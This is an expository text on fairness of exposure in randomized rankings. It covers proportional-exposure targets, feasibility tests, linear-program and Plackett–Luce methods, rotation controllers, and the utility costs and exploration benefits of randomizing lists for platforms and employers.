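Three targets have been proposed for groups. The first gives men and women equal average exposure, ignoring the scores. Even if the women scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they would appear near the top as often as the men. The second makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average score. The third makes each group's average clicks proportional to its average score.

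These targets still allow large differences within a group, so the second man can get much less exposure than the first. To prevent this, a principal can treat each applicant as a group of one. This works for exposure but has a strange result for clicks. If an item's clicks equal its exposure times its score, as in a simple model, making clicks proportional to score requires giving everyone equal exposure, as a completely random order does.

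In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) apply proportionality to individuals from the start. They argue that attention falls steeply down a list because of how people read, regardless of how good the candidates are. They borrow the principle of equity from theories of distributive justice and present it as a moral claim that people's rewards should be proportional to what they contribute.

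Unlike merit sampling, proportional exposure doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose an ad platform knows for certain that two ads have long-run click rates of 6 and 5 percent. Merit sampling always puts the better ad first, but proportional exposure does so only 70 percent of the time. Someone who supports randomization only because predictions are unreliable has no reason to accept that result.

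### When no ranking meets the target

Exposure often cannot be exactly proportional to score. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the position weights are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. Dividing the total weight in proportion to score would give Ana 0.913, Ben 0.761 and Cleo 0.457. But last place has a weight of 0.5, so Cleo would get more than her share even if she came last every time.

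*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) gives an exact test for whether a target is possible. The test sorts the target exposures and the position weights from smallest to largest. The smallest target must be at least the smallest weight, the two smallest targets must add up to at least the sum of the two smallest weights, and so on, and the totals of the two lists must be equal. Cleo's target fails the first comparison.

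The result depends on how fast attention falls. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the targets become 0.786, 0.655 and 0.393, and they pass every comparison. If only first place gets any attention, the targets are the chances of coming first, or 43 percent for Ana, 36 for Ben and 21 for Cleo. Merit sampling gives them almost the same chances (44, 35 and 21 percent) whatever the position weights are. An exposure rule, by contrast, can treat the same three people quite differently if the principal misjudges how employers read a list.

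When a target is impossible, the principal can aim for the closest achievable exposures. Kletti and colleagues measure closeness by the ordinary geometric distance between the target and achievable exposures. For our three applicants, the closest solution always ranks Cleo last and takes the missing 0.043 equally from Ana and Ben. Ana then goes first 71 percent of the time and Ben 29 percent.

Biega and colleagues relax the target in another way, requiring only that total attention over many rankings be proportional to total score. Repeating the same list wouldn't solve Cleo's case, because she gets at least 0.5 each time. But if she is a strong applicant for other jobs, her total score rises and the totals may match. *What's in a Query* (2025) also adds up attention and scores across different searches, adjusting each list without knowing which searches will come next.

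These totals combine attention from every search as if it were interchangeable. An accountant who deserved more attention from firms hiring accountants might instead get it from firms hiring bookkeepers, whose jobs the accountant doesn't want. Kletti and colleagues avoid this by balancing exposure separately for each query, but they assume that users repeat each query many times.

As another solution, Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates whom the fairness rule doesn't cover. With a fourth applicant on the list, Cleo could sometimes drop to fourth place, where the weight is 0.43, and her average could fall to 0.457. This satisfies the formula by giving Cleo less attention than before, which is hard to defend as an improvement in fairness.

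### From a table to a set of orders

To find the best ranking that meets the targets, Singh and Joachims use a *linear program*, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the entries p(i,j) of the rank-probability table. The program maximizes the expected utility,

Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i,j) × sᵢ × wⱼ,

where sᵢ is candidate i's score and wⱼ is the weight of position j. No entry may be negative, and each row and column must sum to 1. The principal then adds its fairness constraints. For example, to make Ana's and Ben's exposures proportional to their scores, it requires that

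0.5 × (Ana's exposure) − 0.6 × (Ben's exposure) = 0.

Without any fairness constraints, the solution is the fixed sort. Singh and colleagues later used the same kind of program to find φ-fair rankings.

If the constraints fix every candidate's exposure, the program has nothing left to maximize, because expected utility is just the sum of each score times the corresponding exposure. It only has to find a table that fits. For weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, one such table is:

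| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Ben | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| Cleo | 0% | 36% | 64% |

A site can't draw a name for each position separately from this table, because Ana might come both first and second. It has to draw a complete order instead. The *Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem* guarantees that, for any table whose rows and columns each sum to 1, complete orders can be assigned probabilities that reproduce the table.

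To find the mixture, we start with any order that has no zeros in the table, such as Ana, Ben, Cleo. Its entries are 57, 21 and 64 percent. The smallest is 21, so this order gets a probability of 21 percent, and we subtract 21 from each entry, which leaves zero for Ben in second place. The order Ben, Ana, Cleo then has 43 in all three entries, so it gets 43 percent. Subtracting that leaves 36 percent for the order Ana, Cleo, Ben. The site draws one of these three orders with those probabilities.

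Other tables can meet the same targets. One gives all three applicants the same exposures as before but puts Cleo first 9 percent of the time and last the other 91 percent. The program scores the two tables equally, but if the employer interviews only the top applicant, Cleo has a chance of an interview only under this second table.

This method is slow for long lists. Kletti and colleagues estimate that solving the linear program takes time proportional to n⁵ for n candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that is on the order of a million billion steps, and the mixture may contain up to 998,002 orders. Their own method works directly with the n exposures instead of the table. It takes time proportional to n² log n, or roughly ten million steps for 1,000 candidates, and needs at most 1,000 orders. It requires exposure to depend only on position, as in all the examples here.

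The problem is also smaller when the page shows only the top k positions. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) shows how to use a table that covers only those positions. For ten positions and 1,000 candidates, the table has 10,000 entries instead of a million. The method then fills in the missing columns so that the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem still applies.

### Adding noise and sorting

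A faster approach skips both the table and the list of orders. The *Plackett–Luce model* fills the positions from the top, and at each step candidate i's chance of getting the next place is

e^(sᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over the remaining candidates).

The number T is the *temperature*, which sets how random the order is. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it changes the chances of coming first as follows:

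| Temperature | Ana first | Ben first | Cleo first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.8% |

A computer can draw a complete order with a single sort. For each candidate, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln U), called Gumbel noise, to s/T. It then sorts the candidates by the result. The whole procedure takes little longer than an ordinary sort.

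The method works as if each candidate had a bell that could ring at any moment, with candidate i's bell ringing at a rate of e^(sᵢ/T). If one candidate's rate is twice another's, its bell is twice as likely to ring first. The time already spent waiting doesn't affect how much longer the remaining bells take, so the same rule decides who is second, third and so on. The resulting order follows the Plackett–Luce model. Adding Gumbel noise to each sᵢ/T and sorting by the sums gives the same order, because the sums are the negative logarithms of the waiting times.

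If everybody has the same temperature, the model will usually miss some candidates' exposure targets. At a temperature of 0.1 and with the original position weights, Ana, Ben and Cleo get exposures of about 0.89, 0.71 and 0.53, while their targets are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.46. Like the slope of the Clipped Linear Lottery, the temperature has no built-in connection to how uncertain the scores are.

Randomness alone doesn't correct scores that favour one group. A small experiment in *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) retrieved short biographies of notable people for a language model to use in its answers, from a collection with equal numbers of women and men. Women got 12.5 percent of the exposure under a fixed sort and 9.4 percent under Plackett–Luce sampling, a difference small enough to be chance. Another version tracked women's exposure as it filled the five places and adjusted the chances to match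 a target of half, which gave women 52.3 percent.

### Training a model to meet exposure targets

A principal can train the scoring model to meet its targets instead of adjusting the ranking afterwards. Most machine-learning models learn by *gradient methods*, which make many small changes to the model that each reduce a measure of error. These methods don't work directly on a fixed sort, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order the same, and when the order does change, two candidates switch places abruptly. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a small change in a score slightly changes everyone's expected exposure, so the training procedure can calculate which changes reduce the error.

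Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, developed a method that can use almost any measure of error based on exposure. One such measure averages

(eᵢrⱼ − eⱼrᵢ)²

over all pairs of candidates, where e is exposure and r is the merit recorded in the training data. It is zero when exposure is exactly proportional to merit. Because it is a penalty instead of a strict requirement, the model can still get as close as possible when the target is out of reach.

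There are too many possible orders to calculate exposure exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. Oosterhuis and colleagues count both where each candidate landed in the sampled orders and the chance that each remaining candidate had of taking each place. If Ana had a 70 percent chance of first place but Ben got it, Ana still gets credit for the 70 percent. This makes the estimate less noisy than counting only where candidates landed.

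The researchers tested the method on search data with 30,000 queries and about 125 documents per query. PL-Rank, an earlier method by Oosterhuis, became unstable within 250 passes through the data. This had gone unnoticed partly because one earlier test stopped after 40 passes. With 1,000 sampled orders per estimate, the new method scored 0.481 for ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and PL-Rank scored 0.449. But a standard training method that compares each result with the average scored 0.479, so most of the improvement didn't require the new estimator. The new method takes more calculations than PL-Rank, roughly 16 times as many for 100 sampled orders and ten positions, but the researchers found that this made little difference on graphics processors.

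### Rotating candidates instead of drawing lots

If a site shows the same list many times, it can meet exposure targets without randomness. The probabilities of 21, 43 and 36 percent in the earlier mixture are rounded from 3/14, 6/14 and 5/14, so over 14 searches the site can show the three orders exactly three, six and five times. If it instead drew an order at random for each search, the most common one would appear six times on average but could easily appear four or eight times. Kletti and colleagues recommend a fixed schedule that spreads each order evenly over time, because exposures then stay closer to their targets.

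Another option is a *controller*, which keeps a running record of exposure and gives a bonus to candidates who have fallen behind. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, describe one called FairCo, which Marco Morik and others introduced in 2020. It sorts by

score + λ × (number of past searches) × (gap in exposure per unit of merit),

where the gap is measured from the candidate who has had the most exposure relative to merit. The principal chooses λ to set the strength of the correction.

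Suppose the applicants with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 have merits equal to their scores. In the first search, the one with 0.80 ranks first and gets 1/0.80 = 1.25 units of exposure per unit of merit, while the other ranks second and gets 0.63/0.79 = 0.80, a gap of 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the second applicant gets a bonus of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which raises their adjusted score to 0.835 and puts them first in the next search. The two then mostly alternate, with the first applicant occasionally getting an extra turn on top.

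A controller can work badly when its target is impossible. Cleo gets more than her target share even in last place, so Ana's and Ben's bonuses keep growing until the scores for a particular search hardly matter.

Biega and colleagues instead solve an optimization problem for each new list, choosing the order that brings everyone's total attention closest to the target while keeping at least a minimum share of the fixed sort's quality. In a simulation with 100 equally good candidates and all attention on first place, each candidate came first once every 100 lists. When the scores fell exponentially down the list, even a 50 percent minimum prevented any reordering.

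They also tested the method on Airbnb listings, including 3,944 in Boston. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only 100 listings at a time, choosing the highest-scoring ones needed to maintain quality and those furthest behind on attention. Sometimes no listing that was behind could go on top without lowering quality too much. The method then returned to the fixed sort, and unfairness grew until a higher-scoring listing had fallen far enough behind.

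Rotation suits ads and rental listings better than one-time job applicants, who may not appear in a later list where they could make up for a low place. Even on a question-and-answer site, where the same people reappear, Biega and colleagues found that each person appeared in relatively few lists and that balancing attention took longer. A random draw at least gives a one-time applicant a chance at a high place before the employer decides.

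### How much one draw can differ from another

An employer who searches once sees only one of the possible orders, which may be much worse than the average. Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, studies how much randomizing a list can change its ranking quality. The change depends on where the relevant items start and how far randomization moves them.

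Suppose only one of ten documents is relevant, and we measure a ranking's quality as 1 divided by that document's position. Moving the document from first place to a random other position changes quality by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.18 if it starts in fifth place. When a method mostly moves documents by a few places, the change is smaller and doesn't grow with the length of the list. This favours randomizing among candidates with similar scores, since they are usually close together in the ranking.

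Ganguly tested a formula based on this analysis on three systems from a 2022 search competition, using 48 queries and 100 lists per query. Ganguly used the first ten lists to estimate how far each system moved documents, then used the formula to predict an upper limit on how much quality would change in the rest. The limit held for most lists, whose quality changed little, but often failed for those that changed most, so a platform worried about occasional terrible lists can't rely on it.

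Ganguly suggests that platforms could discard orders with a high predicted risk. But those orders may be the ones that move low-scoring candidates up, so the remaining orders might miss the exposure targets. Using the formula also requires knowing which items are relevant. A search engine can estimate this from clicks, but an employer usually has no comparable data for new applicants.

A principal can sometimes reduce the variation without changing anyone's average exposure. Of the two tables that give Cleo the same exposure, one moves her between second and third place, while the other usually puts her last and occasionally first. The first table is more predictable for both Cleo and the employer, but it never puts her first.

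Singh and Joachims recommend basing the random draw on a *hash* of the user's identity so that the list stays the same when someone repeats a search. A hash is a number computed from the identity, and it is always the same for the same user. The site uses this number as the *seed*, or starting point, for its random number generator. Another recruiter may see a different order. An auditor who has the seed, the scores and the software can reproduce the list.

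With Gumbel noise, the site can calculate a separate seed for each combination of recruiter, job and applicant. When a new person applies, everyone else keeps the same noise and stays in the same relative order. But reusing seeds means that luck no longer averages out over repeated searches. If one recruiter runs the same search 50 times, an applicant with an unlucky draw gets that same draw every time.

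### Whether attention is the right thing to share

Exposure matters to candidates mainly because it can lead to outcomes such as an interview or a sale. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* that an employer may interview only the applicants at the top. Exposure further down the list is then worthless, but it still counts towards most fairness targets. With the usual weights, positions 6 to 10 together carry 1.60 units of exposure, almost as much as the 1.63 for the first two positions. A group could hold all five lower positions and get no interviews if the employer interviews only the top five.

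Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model to reduce the gap between two groups' exposure in only the top K positions. The principal needs to know people's groups during training but not when it ranks new applicants, which could help an employer that doesn't have that information or isn't allowed to use it. The trained model still sorts by its scores, so it settles near-ties at the cut-off as arbitrarily as before.

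The same exposure can be worth much more to a seller at some times than at others. A restaurant, for example, gains more from a high position at lunchtime than in mid-afternoon. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose making income, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. They calculate income as exposure times what a unit of exposure earns at that moment. Their algorithm builds each list from the top, choosing for each position the item with the best combination of relevance and improvement in income fairness. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of positions.

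The algorithm had the lowest income unfairness of the methods Li and colleagues compared, but the test was partly artificial. They took patterns of income over time from advertising and shopping records and assigned them arbitrarily to documents from unrelated search datasets. They also assumed that the platform knows how much each unit of exposure earns. Equal income is also a debatable goal. If two sellers are equally relevant but one earns half as much per view, the platform has to show that seller twice as often. Among equally relevant advertisers, an ad platform would therefore give the most space to those who earn the least per view.

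Kishimoto and colleagues object that most platforms prioritize keeping users over equalizing exposure. On a large Japanese dating site, users with few matches were more likely to leave, and the first few matches made the biggest difference. Their method, MRet, estimates how each additional match would affect a person's chance of staying, then sorts profiles by the combined benefit to the viewer and the person shown. Sorting this way avoids rank-probability tables, which they consider to require too much computation for sites with many users.

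In a simulation with 2,000 users, MRet kept more people on the site than FairCo did, even though it made only about 70 percent as many matches as a method that maximized matches. In a second simulation based on data from the dating site, FairCo kept fewer users than the method that maximized matches. FairCo gave people matches without considering how many they needed to stay.

This is good evidence against assuming that fair exposure will keep users, but retention has its own problems as a goal. MRet gives less help to people who would stay anyway, including those who stay because they have no better option. Retention also suits hiring poorly, since someone who finds a good job through the site has less reason to come back.

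## What random orders cost the platform

If its predicted scores are right, a platform cannot gain immediate utility by randomizing, because the fixed sort already has the highest expected utility. The loss can be anywhere from zero to almost all of that utility, depending on the candidates and the number of places. It also depends on how researchers measure it. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the loss from merit sampling is 5, 16 or 75 percent under different measures.

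### One ranking, several costs

With position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, merit sampling gives the principal an expected utility of 1.012, or 95 percent of the sort's 1.065. If the employer interviews only the top applicant, the chance that this person is suitable falls from 0.6 under the sort to 0.501 under merit sampling, or 84 percent of the sort's figure. That is about one fewer suitable interviewee for every ten vacancies.

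The 95 percent looks better than it is. Third place carries half the weight of first place, so even the worst order, with Cleo at the top and Ana at the bottom, keeps 86 percent of the sort's utility. A completely random order keeps 93 percent. To correct for this, Devic and colleagues use a scale on which the worst order scores 0 and the sort scores 1:

normalized utility = (utility − worst utility) / (sort's utility − worst utility).

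| | Weights 1, 0.63, 0.5 | One interview |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sort | 1.065 | 0.600 |
| Merit sampling | 1.012 | 0.501 |
| Completely random order | 0.994 | 0.467 |
| Worst order | 0.915 | 0.300 |
| Merit sampling as a share of the sort | 95% | 84% |
| Merit sampling from worst (0) to sort (1) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Merit sampling from random (0) to sort (1) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The normalized results for the two sets of weights are almost the same. But this scale also makes losses look small, because it starts from the worst order, which no platform would choose, and a random order already scores about 0.5. The last row starts instead from a random order, which needs no model. By this measure, merit sampling keeps only a quarter of the predictions' value to the employer.

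### Two ways to reduce the loss

A principal can give up some fairness for more utility by aiming for a φ-fair ranking, which puts each candidate in the top k at least φ times as often as they belong there. The simpler of the two methods Singh and colleagues describe is to use merit sampling with probability φ and show the fixed sort the rest of the time. The loss is φ times the loss from merit sampling alone. With φ = 0.5, the principal keeps 97.5 percent of the sort's utility in the three-applicant example instead of 95 percent. As long as merits are never negative, the mixture loses at most a fraction φ of the sort's utility.

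The mixture loses some stability as well as some fairness. With φ = 0.5, swapping scores of 0.501 and 0.499 still changes each applicant's chance of ranking first by about 50 percentage points, because half the lists use the fixed sort.

The second way is to solve a linear program for the φ-fair rank-probability table with the highest utility, then draw from a set of orders that reproduces the table's probabilities. Singh and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three candidates. One is certain to be suitable, and the other two each have a 50 percent chance of being suitable. The first two positions have equal weight and the third has none, as when an employer interviews two people.

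Any order that puts the certain candidate in the top two is optimal and finds 1.5 suitable people on average. Merit sampling finds 1.458, because it puts the certain candidate last one time in 12. The employer could instead always interview the certain candidate, choose the other interviewee by coin flip, and flip another coin to decide which of them goes first. The certain candidate then comes first 50 percent of the time, which is 6/7 of the 58.3 percent it should be. No other ratio in the table is lower, so this ranking is 6/7-fair, and it still finds 1.5 suitable people on average. A mixture of the sort and merit sampling with φ = 6/7 would find 0.036 fewer.

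The program reduces the loss by moving strong candidates between positions that matter equally, or almost equally, to the principal. The reduction is small for Ana, Ben and Cleo, from 2.5 to 2.4 percent with φ = 0.5 and the usual weights. If the employer interviews only one person, the program does no better than the mixture, because both give Ben and Cleo their minimum chances of first place and leave the rest to Ana. Singh and colleagues consider the program practical for several hundred candidates, while the mixture takes little longer than a sort.

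### Films and conference papers

Singh and colleagues measured the loss on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings from 1 to 5. They estimated each film's average rating from a tenth of the data, then ranked 40 randomly chosen films from one genre, repeating this 20 times. They scored the rankings by discounted gain (utility with the usual logarithmic position weights) as a share of the maximum possible. Merit sampling scored less than one percentage point below the fixed sort. When they tried other position weights, amounts of data and assumptions about the ratings, the loss was at most 2 percent. For a given φ, the linear program did better than the mixture, especially when φ was high.

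They add that companies would consider a 2 percent drop "quite substantial", though not catastrophic. The rating scale also makes the loss look small, since a badly ranked film still contributes its two or three points. If 40 films had average ratings spread evenly from 2.5 to 4.5, a random order would keep 94 percent of the sort's discounted gain and the worst order would keep 88 percent. A 2 percent loss would then be about a third of the loss from ignoring the ratings altogether.

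The researchers also tested merit sampling on real users of their paper recommender at the 2020 KDD conference. They randomly assigned everyone who signed up to sorted or sampled lists, but about half never used the system. That left 213 users with sorted lists and 248 with sampled ones.

| | Sorted lists | Sampled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of exposure (Gini) | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages viewed per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
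| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Calendar additions per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs opened per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Sampling lowered the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every paper got the same exposure, and roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users viewed the same number of pages, but those with sampled lists read 28 percent fewer abstracts and added 41 percent fewer papers to their calendars. They made almost twice as many bookmarks, although only 16 people in one group and 13 in the other bookmarked anything.

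None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much, but the test was too small to rule out a large harm. In the sorted group, 43 percent of users read at least one abstract, compared with 41 percent in the sampled group. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 11.5 percentage points to a rise of 6.6. The averages per user are probably even less certain because a few very active people can shift them. If the standard deviation was twice the average, the test could reliably detect only changes of about half the average or more.

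Commercial platforms look for much smaller effects. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes an online shop's test designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in the purchase rate. Detecting a 1 percent change in the share of KDD users who read an abstract would take about 200,000 users in each group. The KDD conference was also an easy setting for randomization because each user looked at about 54 papers, so a good paper could drop several places and still be seen.

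### Census and student records

Devic and colleagues measured normalized utility on the census and student data from their retraining experiment, with lists of 20, 40 and 60 people. Merit sampling scored about 0.73 on the census data and 0.86 on the student data, compared with 0.62 and 0.76 for the Plackett–Luce model and 0.55 and 0.56 for a completely random order. List length made almost no difference.

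Much of the gap between these losses of 27 and 14 percent and the 1 or 2 percent on MovieLens comes from measuring them on different scales. In the example with 40 films, a 2 percent loss of discounted gain would correspond to a normalized utility of 0.83, and a 1 percent loss to 0.91.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the data. Average film ratings are high and differ by only a point or two, while one person's chance of being employed can be many times another's. For 40 applicants with probabilities of being suitable spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rough calculation shows that merit sampling loses 10 percent of the sort's discounted gain, the measure used for MovieLens. Its normalized utility is 0.72, close to the census result.

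The census and student results are also measured against the model's predictions as if they were true, so the sort is guaranteed a perfect score. Singh and colleagues point out that on MovieLens, uncertain estimates lower the utility of both the sort and merit sampling. If the sort's scores are often wrong, a platform loses less real value by departing from them.

The comparison with Plackett–Luce is less informative because Devic and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which makes the ranking nearly random when scores lie between 0 and 1. A lower temperature would have lost less utility. The results therefore show that Plackett–Luce loses a lot of utility at this temperature, but not that merit sampling loses the least of any randomization method.

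### Live tests on commercial platforms

Some of the largest losses were at Airbnb, the home-rental site. In *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb*, Haldar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that randomly shuffling the top results in a list can reduce bookings by 8 percent and discounted gain by as much as 5 percent. If the two fall in proportion, a 2 percent loss of discounted gain would mean about 3 percent fewer bookings. For comparison, Airbnb counted a 1.9 percent increase in bookings among its largest improvements in several years. A shuffle ignores the scores of the results it reorders, so merit sampling should cause smaller losses.

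When the company shuffled the results behind the pins on a map, bookings did not change. Pins are not arranged in a list, and Haldar and colleagues conclude that users give them all equal attention. Bookings did depend on which homes appeared. Showing a random 14 of the best 18 homes reduced bookings by 1.5 percent compared with showing all 18, whereas keeping only the homes most likely to be booked had increased them. Similarly, an employer that interviews everyone on a shortlist loses nothing by shuffling the order of the interviews, but choosing at random whom to interview means missing some stronger applicants.

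Thumbtack, where customers hire plumbers, wedding planners and other professionals, wanted to measure the effect of position but decided against fully randomizing its lists. Demsyn-Jones (2022) writes in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* that full randomization would have led to fewer successful matches and might have damaged the company's reputation. Thumbtack instead swapped one pair of neighbouring results in each list it randomized. Demsyn-Jones also suggests that customers who notice a senseless order may stop trusting the ranking and read the list differently. A short test could miss this change in behaviour.

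ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, shows only three recommended items at a time. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports a seven-day test there with more than 13 million impressions. Visitors clicked 0.50 percent of the time when the shop chose items by Thompson sampling and 0.35 percent when it chose them at random. Random choice, which ignores the click data, therefore had a 30 percent lower click rate. The test did not include a fixed sort, so we can't tell from it how many clicks Thompson sampling itself loses compared with one.

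The game platform Roblox also compared sampling with a completely random choice, using recorded traffic. In *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses merit sampling to shortlist versions of an ad before a slower model chooses among them for each user. Merit sampling raised the predicted rate at which users entered the advertised game by 8.14 percent, while a random shortlist of the same size raised it by 2.80 percent.

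The sampled shortlist captured 44 percent of the gain from passing every version to the second model, while passing on over 40 percent fewer versions. This doesn't measure the loss from sampling alone, because any shortlist leaves out some versions. The second model helps limit that loss because it can still reject a weak ad that made the shortlist by luck. These figures are predictions for replayed traffic, but Han and colleagues report that Roblox adopted the sampling method after a live test.

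Platforms can also limit the loss by randomizing very little. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that satisfied engagement on a Google recommendation system fell by 0.16 percent with a 1 percent exploration slot and by 0.19 percent with a 2 percent slot. All these figures leave out later gains from the data, such as the improvement in user satisfaction that *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) measured over three months.

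The choice of measure affects the results of tests with people too. In a user study described in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), average satisfaction was 0.79 with a search engine's original lists and 0.65 with randomized ones, a drop of 18 percent. But the share of lists that failed completely rose only from 17 to 18 percent. Most people could still find something useful if they looked for longer. A platform that counted only complete failures would conclude that the order hardly mattered.

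### When the loss is large

For an employer choosing one of two applicants, the loss depends on the difference d between their probabilities of being suitable. If their chances are independent, merit sampling picks the weaker applicant with probability (1 − d)/2, and each such choice costs d, so the expected loss is

d(1 − d)/2.

When two candidates score 0.501 and 0.499, merit sampling lowers the chance of picking a suitable person by only 0.1 percentage points, because both are almost equally likely to be suitable. The loss is largest when the scores differ by 0.5. At 0.75 and 0.25, the chance falls from 75 to 62.5 percent. At 0.9 and 0.1, merit sampling reverses the order less often, and the loss is 8 percentage points. Under the earlier rule, which randomizes only when scores are within 5 percentage points, the loss never exceeds 0.6 percentage points. Randomizing close calls therefore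 does little harm, and most of the loss from merit sampling comes from ranking clearly weaker candidates first.

The loss is larger when an employer can interview only a few applicants. Among the 40 applicants with evenly spread scores, the applicant ranked first by the sort is certain to be suitable, while the one ranked first by merit sampling is suitable about two-thirds of the time. An employer with one interview therefore loses about a third of its expected utility, and one with ten interviews loses about a quarter. Over the whole list, with the usual weights, the loss is 10 percent.

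An arbitrary shuffle lowers quality more when the model is accurate, because the best candidates are already at the top, where Ganguly found that moving them changes quality the most. Merit sampling avoids much of this loss if the posterior is narrow and the platform samples long-run click rates. If the platform instead samples whether the next user will click, the top slot for the earlier pair of ads, with click rates of 6 and 1 percent, would get about 3.6 clicks per 100 views instead of 6, a loss of 40 percent.

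A wide posterior can also hurt results. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system that chooses which photos to display, often with no record of how users respond to them. In live use, a version of Thompson sampling initially did substantially worse than picking the photo with the best predicted response, then gradually closed the gap as data came in. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (Yankov, 2015), an offline analysis at Microsoft, compared several ways of adding Thompson sampling to a ranked list. The loss of clicks varied by method, and in some cases clicks increased even while the system was exploring.

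Merit sampling does worst when a safe candidate competes with many long shots. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a job site recommends one applicant. One majority-group applicant is known to have a merit of 1. One minority applicant has slightly more merit and the others have none, but the site can't tell which one is best. If there are 20 minority applicants and the best has a merit of 1.1, recommending the majority applicant gives the site a utility of 1. Merit sampling never does this, because that applicant is certainly not the best. It picks a minority applicant at random, for an expected utility of 0.055. Choosing at random among all 21 applicants would do better, at 0.1.

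Adding more long shots can bring the expected utility as close to zero as we like, so good results on film ratings don't guarantee a small loss elsewhere. A site that wants a guarantee can mix the random order with the fixed sort. With φ = 0.2, it would recommend the safe applicant 80 percent of the time and lose 19 percent of its utility instead of 94.5 percent.

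## What random orders bring the platform

The proof that sorting is best does not account for what happens after the ranking. The order a platform shows today determines what data it has tomorrow, and candidates change to suit the ranking rule. Because of either effect, a random order that lowers the platform's utility now can raise it later.

### How a sort keeps an early mistake alive

Suppose a site has one ad slot. Ad A has had 100,000 views and a click rate of 5 percent. Ad B is new, and the site's operators don't know that its long-run click rate is 6 percent. B gets four clicks in its first 100 views, so its score is 4 percent. An ad with a long-run rate of 6 percent gets four or fewer clicks in 100 views about 28 percent of the time.

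A fixed sort now shows A on every page. B gets no more views, so its score stays at 4 percent and the site never discovers the mistake. The site loses one click per 100 views, or 10,000 clicks over a million views.

Sorting tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. If B's true rate were 4 percent and it got eight clicks by luck, the sort would show B, and B's score would fall with further views until A replaced it.

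*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes this feedback loop on platforms that receive millions of new items a day. Models that learn from past engagement favour items that are already popular, so it is hard for new items to get the engagement data they need to compete. An employer has the same problem because it sees job performance only for the people it hired. If its model underrates graduates of a new training course, the employer may never interview one, and so never learn that the model is wrong.

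### Thompson sampling and uncertainty bonuses

A platform can break the loop by exploring, which means showing some candidates partly to learn about them. Thompson sampling, the basis of merit sampling, shows each ad with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Suppose the site starts by treating every click rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for B. After four clicks in 100 views, B has a 43 percent chance of being better than A, so it gets about 43 percent of the next views. As more clicks come in, B's share will grow to most of the views if it is better than A and shrink if it is worse.

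An *uncertainty bonus* explores without using chance. The site adds 1.96 standard errors to each ad's estimated click rate and sorts by the total. B gets 4 percent plus a bonus of 3.8 points, or 7.8 percent. A's bonus is only 0.1 points because the site has so much data on it, so B goes first on every page. If B's click rate stays at 4 percent, its bonus shrinks until B falls behind A after about 1,150 views. By then the site has lost about ten clicks, compared with the 10,000 it could lose by giving up on a better ad.

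Exploration can still waste a lot of traffic if most new items are weak. If the site treats every click rate as equally likely, a new ad with no views has a 95 percent chance of beating A. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) criticizes this common starting assumption and instead sets the chance that a new item beats the current leader. For example, if the site started each new ad with a Beta(1, 45) distribution over click rates, with a mean of 2.2 percent, the ad would beat A about 10 percent of the time.

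In a live test on a system that chooses thumbnails for millions of users, this method significantly raised the rate of qualified plays and reduced "regretted impressions". The test provides better evidence about how much to explore than about whether exploring beats a fixed sort.

Platforms can also confine exploration to a small set of items. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest used Thompson sampling to choose promising new items for a separate exploration pool. An item leaves the pool once it has enough positive engagement, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a threshold.

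### Separating quality from position

On a page with two slots, B gets some views even in second place, but its clicks can be misleading. Suppose every viewer looks at the first slot but only half look at the second. With A on top, A gets clicks on 5 percent of pages and B on 3 percent, even though B gets clicks from 6 percent of the people who look at it, compared with 5 percent for A. A site that compares clicks per page would wrongly conclude that A is better, and more data from the same order would strengthen that error.

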